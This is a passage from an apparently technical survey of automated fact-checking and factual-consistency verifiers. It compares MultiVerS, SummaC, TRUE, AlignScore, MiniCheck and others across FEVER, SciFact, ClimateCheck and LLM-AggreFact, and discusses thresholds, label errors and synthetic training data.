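3. From the vector at each sentence's marker, it computes the probability that the sentence is evidence.
4. If the verdict is NEI, it returns no sentences. Otherwise, it returns every sentence with a probability above 0.5, or the likeliest one if none qualifies.

MultiVerS's training loss is the verdict loss plus 15 times the sentence loss. Examples that have a verdict but no marked sentences use only the verdict loss, so the model can still learn from them. Wadden and colleagues used such examples to train it on 58,370 biomedical papers, treating each title as a claim and its abstract as the evidence.

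MultiVerS had an F1 of 84.5 on SciFact pairs whose evidence makes sense alone and 72.7 on pairs whose evidence needs context. A version that selected sentences first, and so lacked that context, dropped further, from 90.7 to 70.0. Another version was trained on whole abstracts but tested only on selected sentences. It found just 13% of the context-dependent cases and usually answered "not enough information" (NEI), which was reasonable given how little text it had.

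### FEVER training with no, few and all target examples

Wadden and colleagues trained MultiVerS on FEVER and then on none, 45 or all of the training claims from SciFact and two COVID-19 datasets, HealthVer and COVID-Fact. In the table, precision is the share of the model's supported and refuted verdicts that are right. Recall is the share of evidence-containing abstracts that get the right verdict. Each cell gives precision, recall and F1:

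| Training data | SciFact | HealthVer | COVID-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 83.8 / 14.0 / 23.9 | 80.0 / 0.7 / 1.3 | 95.8 / 14.5 / 25.2 |
| FEVER, then 45 claims | 72.4 / 43.7 / 54.5 | 56.4 / 50.8 / 53.4 | 74.4 / 74.4 / 74.4 |
| FEVER, then all claims | 64.3 / 72.1 / 67.9 | 77.5 / 76.6 / 77.1 | 77.5 / 77.3 / 77.4 |
| 45 claims only | 20.0 / 30.6 / 24.2 | 38.5 / 40.4 / 39.4 | 67.8 / 67.8 / 67.8 |
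| All claims only | 64.9 / 61.7 / 63.3 | 75.0 / 74.0 / 74.5 | 69.7 / 69.7 / 69.7 |

These scores measure whether the model gives the correct verdict on an abstract, regardless of which sentences it selects. On the stricter measure, which also requires the correct sentences, a model trained only on FEVER has 64.9% precision and 6.5% recall on SciFact.

The high precision in the first row rests on very few verdicts. The percentages and the number of abstracts in each test imply that the model gave 37 supported or refuted verdicts on SciFact, where 222 abstracts contained evidence, and that 31 of those verdicts were right. On COVID-Fact, it gave 48 verdicts for 317 such abstracts, and 46 were right. On HealthVer, it gave 5 verdicts for 599, and 4 were right.

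FEVER training is most useful when the model is then trained on a few target examples. On SciFact, training on 45 claims raises F1 to 54.5 after FEVER training, but only to 24.2 without it. When the model is trained on all the target claims, training on FEVER first adds 3 to 8 points. The COVID-Fact column overstates how well few-shot training works, because 215 of the 317 test pairs are refuted and none are NEI. Always answering "refuted" would score 67.8, the same as the fourth row.

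### Good ranking with the wrong threshold

A verifier answers NEI whenever that is its most probable verdict. It can rank abstracts correctly, giving a higher probability of support to those that do support the claim, and still answer NEI every time. Suppose a verifier produces the scores below, and someone then subtracts 1.5 from every NEI score:

| Abstract | Scores: supported, NEI, refuted | Probabilities before: supported, NEI | Probabilities after: supported, NEI |
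|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 1.0, 2.0, −1.0 | 0.26, 0.71 | 0.57, 0.35 |
| Unrelated | −1.0, 3.0, −1.0 | 0.02, 0.96 | 0.07, 0.86 |

The subtraction corrects the first verdict and leaves the second as it was, without changing anything else in the model.

In the first stage of training MultiVerS, Wadden and colleagues paired each claim with four texts that contained no evidence, so NEI was presumably the right label for at least four pairs in five. In HealthVer's test data, it is right for only one in three. A model trained on such data will need unusually clear evidence to predict any other label. This mismatch can't explain the low recall on SciFact, though, where the system retrieves ten abstracts per claim and most contain no evidence.

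Wadden and colleagues conclude that a few examples can recalibrate a model from another domain but can't teach it the task. The SciFact results fit this conclusion. After training on 45 claims, the model gives 97 more verdicts than before and gets 66 more right. Pan and colleagues' FEVER-trained RoBERTa also did much better on SciFact when NEI was not an option. But training on the 45 claims adjusts all of the model's weights over 20 passes, so the model may have learned more than a new threshold for NEI. A direct test would adjust only the NEI score and keep the weights fixed.

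Results on COVID-Fact show no sign of good ranking. When Wadden and colleagues added scientific papers and clinical trial reports to the FEVER training, the model judged 297 of the 317 pairs as supported or refuted, but only 145 of those verdicts were right. Feng, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *NKT*, report a similar 51% accuracy for a T5 model trained on FEVER, MNLI and two health and science datasets. Labelling errors may partly explain these results, since Wadden and colleagues judged that only about a third of the dataset's software-generated false claims were actually refuted.

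A bad decision rule can hide what a verifier has learned. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested a DeBERTa model, trained on MNLI, FEVER and Adversarial NLI, on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. Its macro-F1 was 0.316, against 0.794 for Qwen3 8B, a small prompted language model. For each claim, DeBERTa processed five retrieved sentences separately. The researchers summed its entailment and contradiction probabilities, weighted by each sentence's relevance, and left out the neutral probabilities. They counted the claim as supported if entailment made up at least 52% of the total, and as refuted if contradiction did.

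Under this rule, the system answers NEI only if the entailment share falls between 48% and 52%. If DeBERTa rates every sentence 97% neutral, 2% entailment and 1% contradiction, the entailment share is two-thirds and the verdict is "supported". Half of the test claims are NEI, so the rule alone guarantees a poor score. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues had tuned the rule on claims without NEI cases, where it reached a macro-F1 of 0.724. The 48-point gap to Qwen3 is therefore weak evidence of how well the NLI model itself transfers.

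### Fine-tuned verifiers and a prompted language model

*SciClaims* compares a small, prompted Llama 3 model with verifiers fine-tuned on each target dataset. This is not a test of transfer, but it does show how much dataset-specific training is worth. The scores are F1:

| Verifier | FEVER | Climate-FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 0.915 | 0.455 | 0.522 |
| MultiVerS, fine-tuned | 0.938 | 0.637 | 0.730 |
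| Llama 3, prompt only | 0.647 | 0.596 | 0.679 |

MultiVerS leads Llama by 29 points on FEVER, but by 4 or 5 on Climate-FEVER and SciFact. RoBERTa-base also beats Llama on FEVER, but loses to it by 14 points on Climate-FEVER and 16 on SciFact. The amount of training data is a likely reason, since FEVER has over 100,000 claims for training and SciFact has about 1,100.

*SciClaims* also compares MultiVerS and Llama on sentences from 120 biomedical documents, using evidence retrieved from 4.7 million abstracts. MultiVerS labelled about 5% of the sentences as supported or refuted, and Llama labelled 61%. A larger language model, used as a judge, agreed with 55% of MultiVerS's labels and 60% of Llama's. MultiVerS's strong tendency to predict NEI thus also appears outside the benchmarks, though many of the retrieved abstracts may have contained no evidence.

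### Nine systems on four datasets

Usmanova and colleagues compared nine systems on SciFact, Climate-FEVER, AVeriTeC and ClimateCheck. For *AVeriTeC* (2023), Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos collected 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and supplied the evidence as questions with answers from the web. Annotators agreed on verdicts with a kappa of 0.619. AVeriTeC has a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking (*ClaimCheck*, 2025).

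According to *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025), ClimateCheck's organisers rewrote climate claims from existing collections as tweet-style statements, so the claims resemble social-media posts but are not quite natural. The evidence comes from 394,269 scientific publications. In *ClimateCheck 2026*, Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the dataset to 958 claims and 4,927 claim-abstract pairs. Each pair has its own label, so one claim can have different verdicts for different abstracts.

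The table gives macro-F1, multiplied by 100. SANCTUARY and AIC CTU were the top two systems in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, and they find their own evidence:

| System | Input | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 23.3 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| Logistic regression on word counts (TF-IDF) | Claim | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | Claim | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 29.3 |
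| Llama 70B | Claim | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 70B | Claim and evidence | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| SANCTUARY | Claim and evidence | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.5 | 38.9 |
| AIC CTU | Claim and evidence | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

A Longformer model that received only the claims has the best score on ClimateCheck. MultiVerS uses the same encoder but also receives the abstracts. Usmanova and colleagues interpret Longformer's score as evidence that ClimateCheck's claims contain cues to their labels. Simple word counts do almost as well. They beat random guessing by 27 points on ClimateCheck but by only 6 on SciFact, although SciFact also has cues. Feng and colleagues found that "has no" and "no known" are typical of SciFact's refuted claims.

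Some of Longformer's success may come from repeated claims. Usmanova and colleagues list 3,199 claims for ClimateCheck, but these must be pairs, since even the enlarged dataset has only 958 claims. If pairs with the same claim ended up in both the training and test data, a claim-only model could have memorised the claim's usual verdict.

The study's most striking result is SANCTUARY's fall in macro-F1 from 70.0 on SciFact to 31.5 on ClimateCheck, but the ClimateCheck figure is doubtful. Usmanova and colleagues also list SANCTUARY's F1 for each label on ClimateCheck as 71 for supported, 45 for refuted and 37 for NEI, which average 51. On the other three datasets, the label averages match the reported macro-F1 to within about a point. If the label scores are correct, SANCTUARY loses 19 points between the two datasets instead of 39, though it still does worse than the claim-only Longformer.

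Scores from ClimateCheck's own competition look much better. Abu Ahmad and colleagues scored a verdict only if annotators had labelled the same claim-abstract pair. Their baseline, a DeBERTa model trained on several NLI datasets, FEVER and ClimateCheck, had an F1 of 0.679, and gpt-oss-120b, a prompted language model, had 0.740. Both scores are weighted by label frequency, and each system was scored on the pairs it had retrieved, so the scores aren't directly comparable with each other or with macro-F1. Still, they suggest that models can judge climate claims against abstracts reasonably well.

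Small differences in scores on any of these datasets mean little. Annotator agreement on Climate-FEVER's evidence labels is low, with a kappa of 0.334. The accuracy scores on Climate-FEVER are also consistent with a test set of only 154 claims, which would give a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 errors from all four datasets, and both models classified 38% of them as labelling mistakes or debatable cases.

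### When retrieved evidence makes verdicts worse

Usmanova and colleagues gave the same two Llama models the claim alone, the claim with retrieved evidence, and the claim with gold evidence. The table shows accuracy. The gold-evidence figures add the reported gains to the scores with retrieved evidence, and are approximate because the two comparisons may have used different search methods:

| Model and evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER |
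|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, none | 31.0% | 46.0% | 52.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama 8B, retrieved | 52.6% | 46.3% | 28.2% | 42.9% |
| Llama 8B, gold | 69% | 65% | 42% | 63% |
| Llama 70B, none | 64.0% | 47.0% | 53.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 70B, retrieved | 70.8% | 47.3% | 34.5% | 44.2% |
| Llama 70B, gold | 85% | 65% | 50% | 66% |

On SciFact, retrieved evidence makes almost no difference, but gold evidence adds about 18 points. This fits the researchers' view that retrieval is the main bottleneck. On Climate-FEVER, retrieved evidence adds 20 points, partly because Llama 70B did so badly without it, labeling more than 85% of the claims as refuted.

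On ClimateCheck, by contrast, both models seem to do worse with gold abstracts than with no evidence, so poor retrieval can't be the whole problem. The informal claims share few words with the abstracts, and a model may fail to connect them even when the evidence is there. Scoring may also contribute, because a verdict that is right for one abstract can be wrong for another.

The comparison on ClimateCheck may be uneven. Every accuracy score for a trained or prompted claim-only model is possible on a test set of 605 examples, but the scores for Llama with retrieved evidence are not. Llama 70B's reported macro-F1 with retrieved evidence is 32, but its per-label scores average 50. If the per-label scores are right, retrieved evidence raised its macro-F1 by 5 points. Evidence lowered Llama 8B's macro-F1 whether we use the reported figure or the average of its per-label scores.

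A further test used Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, on 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck:

| Evidence | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved in one search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Retrieved, with a second search if needed | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Gold | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Retrieved evidence halves Claude's accuracy on AVeriTeC, the dataset where it helped both Llama models. Claude may already have known many of these claims from published fact-checks. When the search returned nothing useful, it may then have answered NEI, which would fit the evidence but count as an error under AVeriTeC's labels. Claude gets only four more verdicts right on AVeriTeC, and one more on ClimateCheck, with gold evidence than with none. It is therefore hard to tell from these scores whether Claude bases its verdicts on the evidence.

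Training a verifier on abstracts that contain no evidence can help it handle bad search results, but it can also lower performance when the evidence is good. Wadden and colleagues trained MultiVerS on SciFact with and without 20 extra abstracts per claim that looked relevant but contained no evidence. When they supplied the right abstracts in the test, the model trained without the extra abstracts had the higher F1, 83.7 against 79.9. When the system had to search for abstracts, that model's F1 fell to 52.5, while the other model scored 72.5. Anyone who tested the models only with the right abstracts would have chosen the worse one for practical use.

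### Adapting the retriever and the verifier to a new topic

Karisani and Ji (2024), in *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set*, tried to adapt both parts of a fact-checking system to a new topic without labelled claims on that topic. They sorted claims from two fact-checking collections, MultiFC and Snopes, by topic and moved systems between topics, for example from politics to business. Their results may not apply to science, where the change in language is greater.

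Their retriever has one encoder for claims and another for documents, and ranks documents by how well the two vectors match. They adapted it in three steps:

1. A language model writes artificial claims for documents on the new topic, and the retriever practises matching them.
2. The retriever trains on labelled claims from the old topic.
3. A copy of the claim encoder trains on claims from the new topic. A second network tries to tell its vectors from those for the old topic, and the copy learns to make them indistinguishable. The same then happens with the document encoder.

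The verifier is a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI and MNLI and then on the old topic. Karisani and Ji added a loss penalty for differences in how its vectors vary between the old topic and the new one. They also trained it on every claim-evidence pair in both orders. The full system gives more weight to documents near the top of the search results.

The table shows average scores on the new topics. NDCG@10 is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results:

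| Part and measure | MultiFC, before | MultiFC, adapted | Snopes, before | Snopes, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, NDCG@10 | 0.685 | 0.784 | 0.657 | 0.710 |
| Verifier with relevant evidence, macro-F1 | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.451 | 0.467 |
| Whole system, macro-F1 | 0.595 | 0.618 | 0.387 | 0.437 |

The retriever improves far more than the verifier, but its improvement hardly affects the final verdicts. Karisani and Ji removed the changes from the full system one at a time, using one pair of topics from each collection. Macro-F1 fell by only 0.3 points in both cases without the retriever's adaptation, by 1.1 and 3.1 points without the verifier's, and by 0.7 and 2.2 points without the extra weight for top results. The verifier receives ten documents, so it may not matter much whether the best one comes first or fifth.

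Karisani and Ji train their verifier on claim-evidence pairs in both orders, which accounts for 0.5 and 1.4 points of its score when tested alone. They argue that a claim and its evidence can swap places in fact-checking, but that isn't generally true, because evidence can entail a claim without the claim entailing the evidence. The gain probably comes from more varied training examples.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the old topic improved the verifier much more than any of these methods did. Before any adaptation, it raised macro-F1 on the new topics from 0.447 to 0.625 on MultiFC and from 0.198 to 0.451 on Snopes.

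## Checking text written by language models

Verifiers can also check whether a language model's summary or answer is faithful to its source. The claim is a sentence the model wrote, and the evidence is a document, often hundreds of words long. FEVER's annotators made false claims by negating a fact or swapping a name, but language models more often write a sentence that is mostly right but distorts one detail. In an example from *TRUE* (2022), French police questioned a politician and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work. A model summarized this as claims that she "worked illegally".

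Language models also add claims that the source doesn't support. If the notice at the Mill Street library reads "open daily, 9 to 5", a summary might say that the library opens on Sundays and is popular with families. The notice supports the first claim but not the second, which may be true and doesn't contradict the notice. Contradictions are rare in the benchmark that *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced, so the benchmark uses only two labels, supported and unsupported. A three-label verifier can be used for this task without retraining by taking its probability for "supported" as the score. *SummaC* reports 74.4% balanced accuracy on summaries with this probability alone, and 74.0% with all three probabilities.

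### Stretching a sentence-pair verifier to a document

NLI models mostly learn from single sentences and can go badly wrong on a whole document. In an example from *SummaC*, an NLI model gave a 91% probability that an article supported a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence. The usual remedy is to split both texts:

1. Cut the document into chunks, which can be sentences, paragraphs or longer blocks.
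2. Cut the generated text into sentences and treat each one as a claim.
3. Run the verifier on every claim with every chunk.
4. For each claim, keep the highest probability of support, since one supporting passage is enough.
5. Combine the claims' scores into one score for the whole text, by taking either their average or their minimum.

Suppose a two-sentence summary gets these probabilities from a document with three chunks:

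| | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The average of the last column is 0.665 and the minimum is 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the summary passes if scored by the average but fails if scored by the minimum.

In *SummaC*'s tests, averaging the sentence scores gave 72.1%, while taking the minimum gave 68.8%. The minimum fits the task better in principle, because a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. A likely reason for its lower result is that one mistakenly low score from the verifier is enough to pull it down. If the verifier wrongly gives low scores to 10% of supported sentences, a faithful three-sentence summary has a 27% chance of containing at least one. The average, however, can hide an unsupported sentence. If nine sentences score 0.95 and an invented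 one scores 0.05, the average is still 0.86. Where users can act on single sentences, it is safer to give a verdict on each one than to combine the scores.

If a verifier takes the highest score over the chunks and wrongly gives a high score to 1% of irrelevant chunks, an unsupported claim has a 39% chance of passing against a document with 50 chunks. Taking the highest score can also lead the verifier to reject a supported claim that combines facts from different chunks, as HoVer's claims do. A second version of SummaC relies less on the highest score. It counts how many chunks fall into each of 50 score ranges, and a small trained layer turns the counts into a score. This raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%.

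The best chunk size depends on the model. The next table shows balanced accuracy when the summary is split into sentences and the scores are combined by taking the highest and then the average:

| Document chunks | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraphs | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Two sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| One sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

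*SummaC* recommends splitting text into single sentences, but only the MNLI model clearly needs short chunks. The model also trained on VitaminC does slightly better with the whole document. VitaminC's evidence is one sentence long, so training on it is not an obvious reason for this. The two models also have different encoders (RoBERTa for the MNLI model, ALBERT for the other), which may explain more of the difference than the training data does.

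The same problem affects the study's comparison of training sets. With single-sentence chunks and the average, the model trained on SNLI scored 66.6%, the one trained on MNLI 70.9%, the one trained on VitaminC 71.1%, and the one trained on both MNLI and VitaminC 72.1%. The first two models use RoBERTa and the last two use ALBERT. The safest conclusions are therefore that training on MNLI gives a score about 4 points higher than training on SNLI, and that adding MNLI to VitaminC raises the score by about a point.

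### TRUE and its mixture of datasets

*TRUE* converted 11 existing datasets to one format with two labels. They cover summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact verification, and include FEVER and VitaminC. *TRUE* evaluates verifiers by the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen faithful text scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, here multiplied by 100. Guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. AUC requires no threshold, so it measures only how well a verifier ranks texts.

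The main NLI model in the study was an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, trained only on Adversarial NLI. It reached 93.2 on FEVER and 88.3 on VitaminC without training on either, and averaged 81.5 on the other nine datasets. SummaC's much smaller model averaged 81.4. A method that generates questions from the text and compares the answers with those from the source averaged 80.7. Combining the three methods by averaging their scores gave 86.0, so they evidently make different mistakes. All three did worse on sources longer than 200 tokens.

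The model most people call "the TRUE model" came later. According to *RARR* (2022), it is a T5 trained on MNLI, SNLI, FEVER, VitaminC, SciTail (science questions) and PAWS (paraphrases). Given the evidence and a claim, it outputs "1" for supported or "0" for unsupported. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) used an 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on the same six datasets to check whether a cited passage supports a model's answer.

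The evidence on how well this mixture transfers is mixed:

- In *AttributionBench* (2024), the TRUE model averaged 80.5 on three test sets without further training. FLAN-T5, a general model of the same size, averaged 71.6. Fine-tuning the TRUE model on the benchmark's own data raised its average only to 83.4.
- *ExpertQA* (2023), a set of experts' questions with models' answers, found that it had high precision but low recall. When it said that a source supported a claim, human judges usually agreed, but it missed many supported claims.
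- *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) found that it agreed with human judgements better than TrueTeacher, a later model meant to improve on it.

### Many tasks in one verifier

AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) greatly widened the range of training data. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes how it works. The training data comes from seven tasks: NLI, fact verification, question answering, paraphrasing, sentence similarity, search and summarisation. Each example becomes a text, a claim and a label. For question-answering datasets, for instance, a language model turns each question and its answer into a claim, and the passage becomes the text. The 4.7 million examples include data from FEVER and VitaminC. The verifier, a RoBERTa-large model, splits each document into chunks of about 350 words and scores each sentence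 of the claim against every chunk. It keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages these scores.

On TRUE's datasets, leaving out the three that resemble its training data, AlignScore had an average AUC of 82.0, against 78.7 for SummaC. Wang and colleagues suspected that much of the training data was unhelpful. Many of the wrong answers that software had generated as negative examples, for example, were actually right. They removed such errors, dropped four datasets and kept at most 20,000 examples from each of the rest. They then compared models by their average AUC on three benchmarks:

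| Encoder and training data | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, all 4.7 million examples (AlignScore) | 83.2 |
| RoBERTa, 452,000 cleaned examples | 84.1 |
| RoBERTa, NLI mix with FEVER | 71.6 |
| DeBERTa, NLI mix with FEVER | 82.1 |
| DeBERTa, 452,000 cleaned examples | 83.6 |
| DeBERTa, NLI mix with FEVER, then cleaned examples | 86.0 |

A RoBERTa model trained on a cleaned tenth of the data performs slightly better than one trained on all of it. More surprisingly, a publicly available DeBERTa model trained only on FEVER and four NLI datasets scores within about a point of AlignScore. A similar RoBERTa model does far worse, so the result depends heavily on the encoder or on the two newer NLI datasets in DeBERTa's training data. FEVER is also one of the many datasets in the test, but this overlap can't explain much of such a high average.

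AlignScore also misses small changes. It scored a claim about Napoleon's wife Marie Louise at 0.99, and still scored it at 0.97 after Wang and colleagues changed her name to "Mari Louze". Adding training examples in which a language model had altered names and numbers raised AUC on altered names from 64.0 to 84.8. However, the test examples were made the same way as the training examples, and the benchmark average rose by only 0.4.

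### Synthetic documents and claims

Unlike AlignScore, *MiniCheck* uses a small amount of synthetic data made for the task. It assumes that existing verifiers fail because they overlook one of several facts in a sentence or can't combine information from different sentences of the document. In one example, a model summarised a discussion by saying that airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. The expert in the transcript disagreed about labour but accepted the point about weather.

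The first way of making training data starts with a claim and writes documents to go with it. One claim says that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the capacity, one sentence says that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people, and the other says that renovations have doubled this.
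3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all the sentences and therefore supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes more documents, each leaving out one sentence. Without the renovations, nothing shows that the stadium holds 3,000 people, so the claim becomes unsupported.
5. Software adds shorter claims made from some of the facts. The document without the renovations still supports the claim that more than 5,000 people were there.

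In step 4, GPT-4 also checks that the missing sentence matters. It rejected 53% of these documents because they still supported the claim.

The second method starts with real news articles. GPT-4 summarises a third of an article in one sentence, software deletes the article's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts still follow from the remaining text. Like VitaminC, both methods pair the same claim with similar documents that require different verdicts, but their claims contain several facts and their evidence is longer.

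The main MiniCheck model is FLAN-T5 with 770 million parameters, trained on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 examples from Adversarial NLI that had fooled earlier models. All the encoders did better when they were trained on the examples with real articles last, perhaps because this moved them back towards the kind of text they would be used on. Three people checked 40 examples of each kind and agreed with about 80% of the labels.

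### Do FEVER and VitaminC suffice?

The same paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of ten datasets labeled by human annotators. Nearly all the claims are sentences written by language models, taken from text such as summaries of news, interviews and council meetings, answers from search engines, and chains of reasoning. The documents average 100 words in one dataset and 1,841 in another. Because the share of unsupported claims ranges from 10% to 77%, the benchmark uses balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets, to score models.

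Most earlier work tuned a separate threshold for each dataset, using labelled examples from it. *MiniCheck* instead fixes the threshold at the middle of each verifier's range, but reports both results:

| Verifier | Training data | Fixed threshold | Tuned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE mixture, 11 billion parameters | NLI datasets, FEVER, VitaminC, PAWS | 61.0% | 62.9% |
| SummaC, highest then average | MNLI, VitaminC | 67.9% | 70.4% |
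| SummaC, trained layer | MNLI, VitaminC, synthetic summaries | 62.1% | 71.3% |
| AlignScore | Seven tasks | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| AlignScore, trained further | The same, then 14,000 synthetic examples | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| MiniCheck without synthetic data | Adversarial NLI | 59.9% | 69.1% |
| MiniCheck | Adversarial NLI, synthetic examples | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4 | Prompt only | 75.3% | – |

Removing the synthetic data lowers MiniCheck's performance by 14.8 points with the fixed threshold of 0.5, but by only 6 points with tuned thresholds. More than half of the gain from synthetic data therefore comes from moving the model's scores to the right side of 0.5, and the rest comes from a better ability to tell supported from unsupported claims.

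SummaC's second version shows the same thing even more clearly. It is 12.6 points behind MiniCheck with the fixed threshold, but only 3.8 behind with tuned thresholds. Its core is a 60-million-parameter ALBERT trained on MNLI and VitaminC, so a model can evidently learn most of what it needs to rank claims from those datasets. This would also explain why NLI-trained models score so well in studies that use AUC. However, tuning requires labelled examples of the text to be checked, and MiniCheck has a real advantage when people who need a verifier have none, which is often the case.

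AlignScore provides a cleaner test of whether the synthetic data adds anything to FEVER and VitaminC, because it had already been trained on both. Further training on 14,000 synthetic examples, equal to 0.3% of its original training data, produced small gains of 2.3 points with the fixed threshold and 1.5 points with tuned thresholds.

The TRUE mixture's results are harder to explain. It is by far the largest of these verifiers and was trained on both FEVER and VitaminC, yet tuning barely helps it. It scores 87% and 69% on two datasets with documents of about 100 words, but 62% or less on all eight datasets with longer documents. Its training data may have suited it only to short passages, but that can't be the whole explanation, because SummaC's model was trained on similar data and does much better on long documents.

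*MiniCheck*'s ablations don't include training the same FLAN-T5 on 14,000 examples from FEVER or VitaminC instead of the synthetic ones, which would be a direct comparison. They do show that the method of making synthetic data matters. When GPT-4 wrote supporting and non-supporting documents in one go, or inserted errors into summaries, verifiers trained on the results did poorly on held-out examples made by the more careful method. However, this test favours training data made in a similar way.

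Splitting claims into separate facts helped on HoVer's four-hop claims but made little difference here. It raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, and it required two to four times as many checks. The main reason to train a small verifier is cost. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with MiniCheck.

### Wrong and debatable labels

Differences of one or two points mean little if many of the labels are wrong. *TRUE* reports that 35 of 80 examples misjudged by all three of its best methods had wrong labels. In a random sample of 100 examples, ten had wrong labels.

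Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, checked labels more systematically. They combined 11 datasets from an enlarged LLM-AggreFact with SciFact, HoVer and CoverBench, a collection of claims whose evidence has a complex format. They first removed claims that nobody could check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to. That removed about 42% of the examples. They then examined 1,749 of the remaining ones:

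1. Four language models judged each claim and gave their reasons. In 40% of cases, at least one disagreed with the label.
2. Other language models checked whether the reasons were complete, coherent and faithful to the document. This left 344 examples.
3. Two of the researchers read each of these and decided whether the label was wrong, the model was wrong or the case was debatable.

They found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 159 debatable cases (9.1%). In one debatable case, the summary says "United" where the article says "Red Devils", and only a reader who knows Manchester United's nickname can tell they are the same team. The two annotators initially agreed on only 52% of the examples, so people find these cases difficult too.

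Correcting the wrong labels and removing the debatable cases changed the ranking. The table shows macro-F1, multiplied by 100, for the five best models without examples in the prompt. This MiniCheck is a newer version with 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Debatable cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
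| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 | 82.9 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 | 81.7 | 11.1 |

MiniCheck drops from second place to fifth. Seo and colleagues conclude that bad labels had hidden the larger models' advantage, which is plausible, but their method favours language models. An example reached the annotators only if at least one of four language models had disagreed with its label and given convincing reasons. If all four agreed with a wrong label, it stayed wrong. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but models such as o1 probably make many of the same judgements. The method also explains why scores in the last column are very low, when guessing would give about 50, because the set consists largely of cases where language models and annotators disagree.

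Adding nine solved examples to the prompt improved 11 of the 12 language models, and o1 with these examples did best of all. Seo and colleagues suggest that examples convey rules for borderline cases that are hard to state in an instruction. If so, a handful of examples can teach a model part of what it would learn from fine-tuning on a dataset. MiniCheck was furthest behind the best model on HoVer and CoverBench, which often require several steps of reasoning. Training on synthetic multi-step examples greatly reduced this weakness without lowering scores elsewhere.

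### Training a model to ask questions

*DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to check a claim one part at a time. The model writes a question about one part, answers it from the document, and repeats this until it has covered the claim, then gives a verdict. A user can therefore see which part of the claim failed.

The model learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several attempts for each claim, software scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A score for the verdict alone would reward a model that asks useless questions and guesses right, so the total score has seven parts. For one of them, a second language model tries to work out the verdict from the answers alone, without the document. It then tries again with each question left out in turn:

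| With all questions | Without this question | Score for the question |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1 |
| Right | Right | +0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 |

The attempt's score is the lowest score among its questions. If two questions score 0 and a third scores −1, the attempt scores −1. Averaging would give −0.33 and partly hide the harmful question.

The training claims come from 14 datasets, including HoVer, FEVEROUS, SciFact and EX-FEVER. Of about 155,000 claims, Roy Dipta and colleagues kept only 5,464. They discarded claims that MiniCheck classified correctly with high confidence, because these were too easy, and claims where its high-confidence prediction differed from the label, because the label might be wrong. They also removed near-duplicates and chose a varied selection from the rest. Random selection gave lower accuracy, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks,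 which again suggests that variety matters more than size.

The finished model has a balanced accuracy of 86.3% on benchmarks related to its training data and 69.8% on others, and roughly matches models four times its size. The gap of 16.5 points may overstate the loss from transfer, since the unfamiliar benchmarks could be harder. One of the 14 training sources, LLM-AggreFact, has no training split, so the researchers presumably used its validation examples. A good score on its test set would therefore not be zero-shot transfer, even with duplicates removed. With only two labels, everything that isn't supported counts as "refuted", even HoVer's unproven claims.

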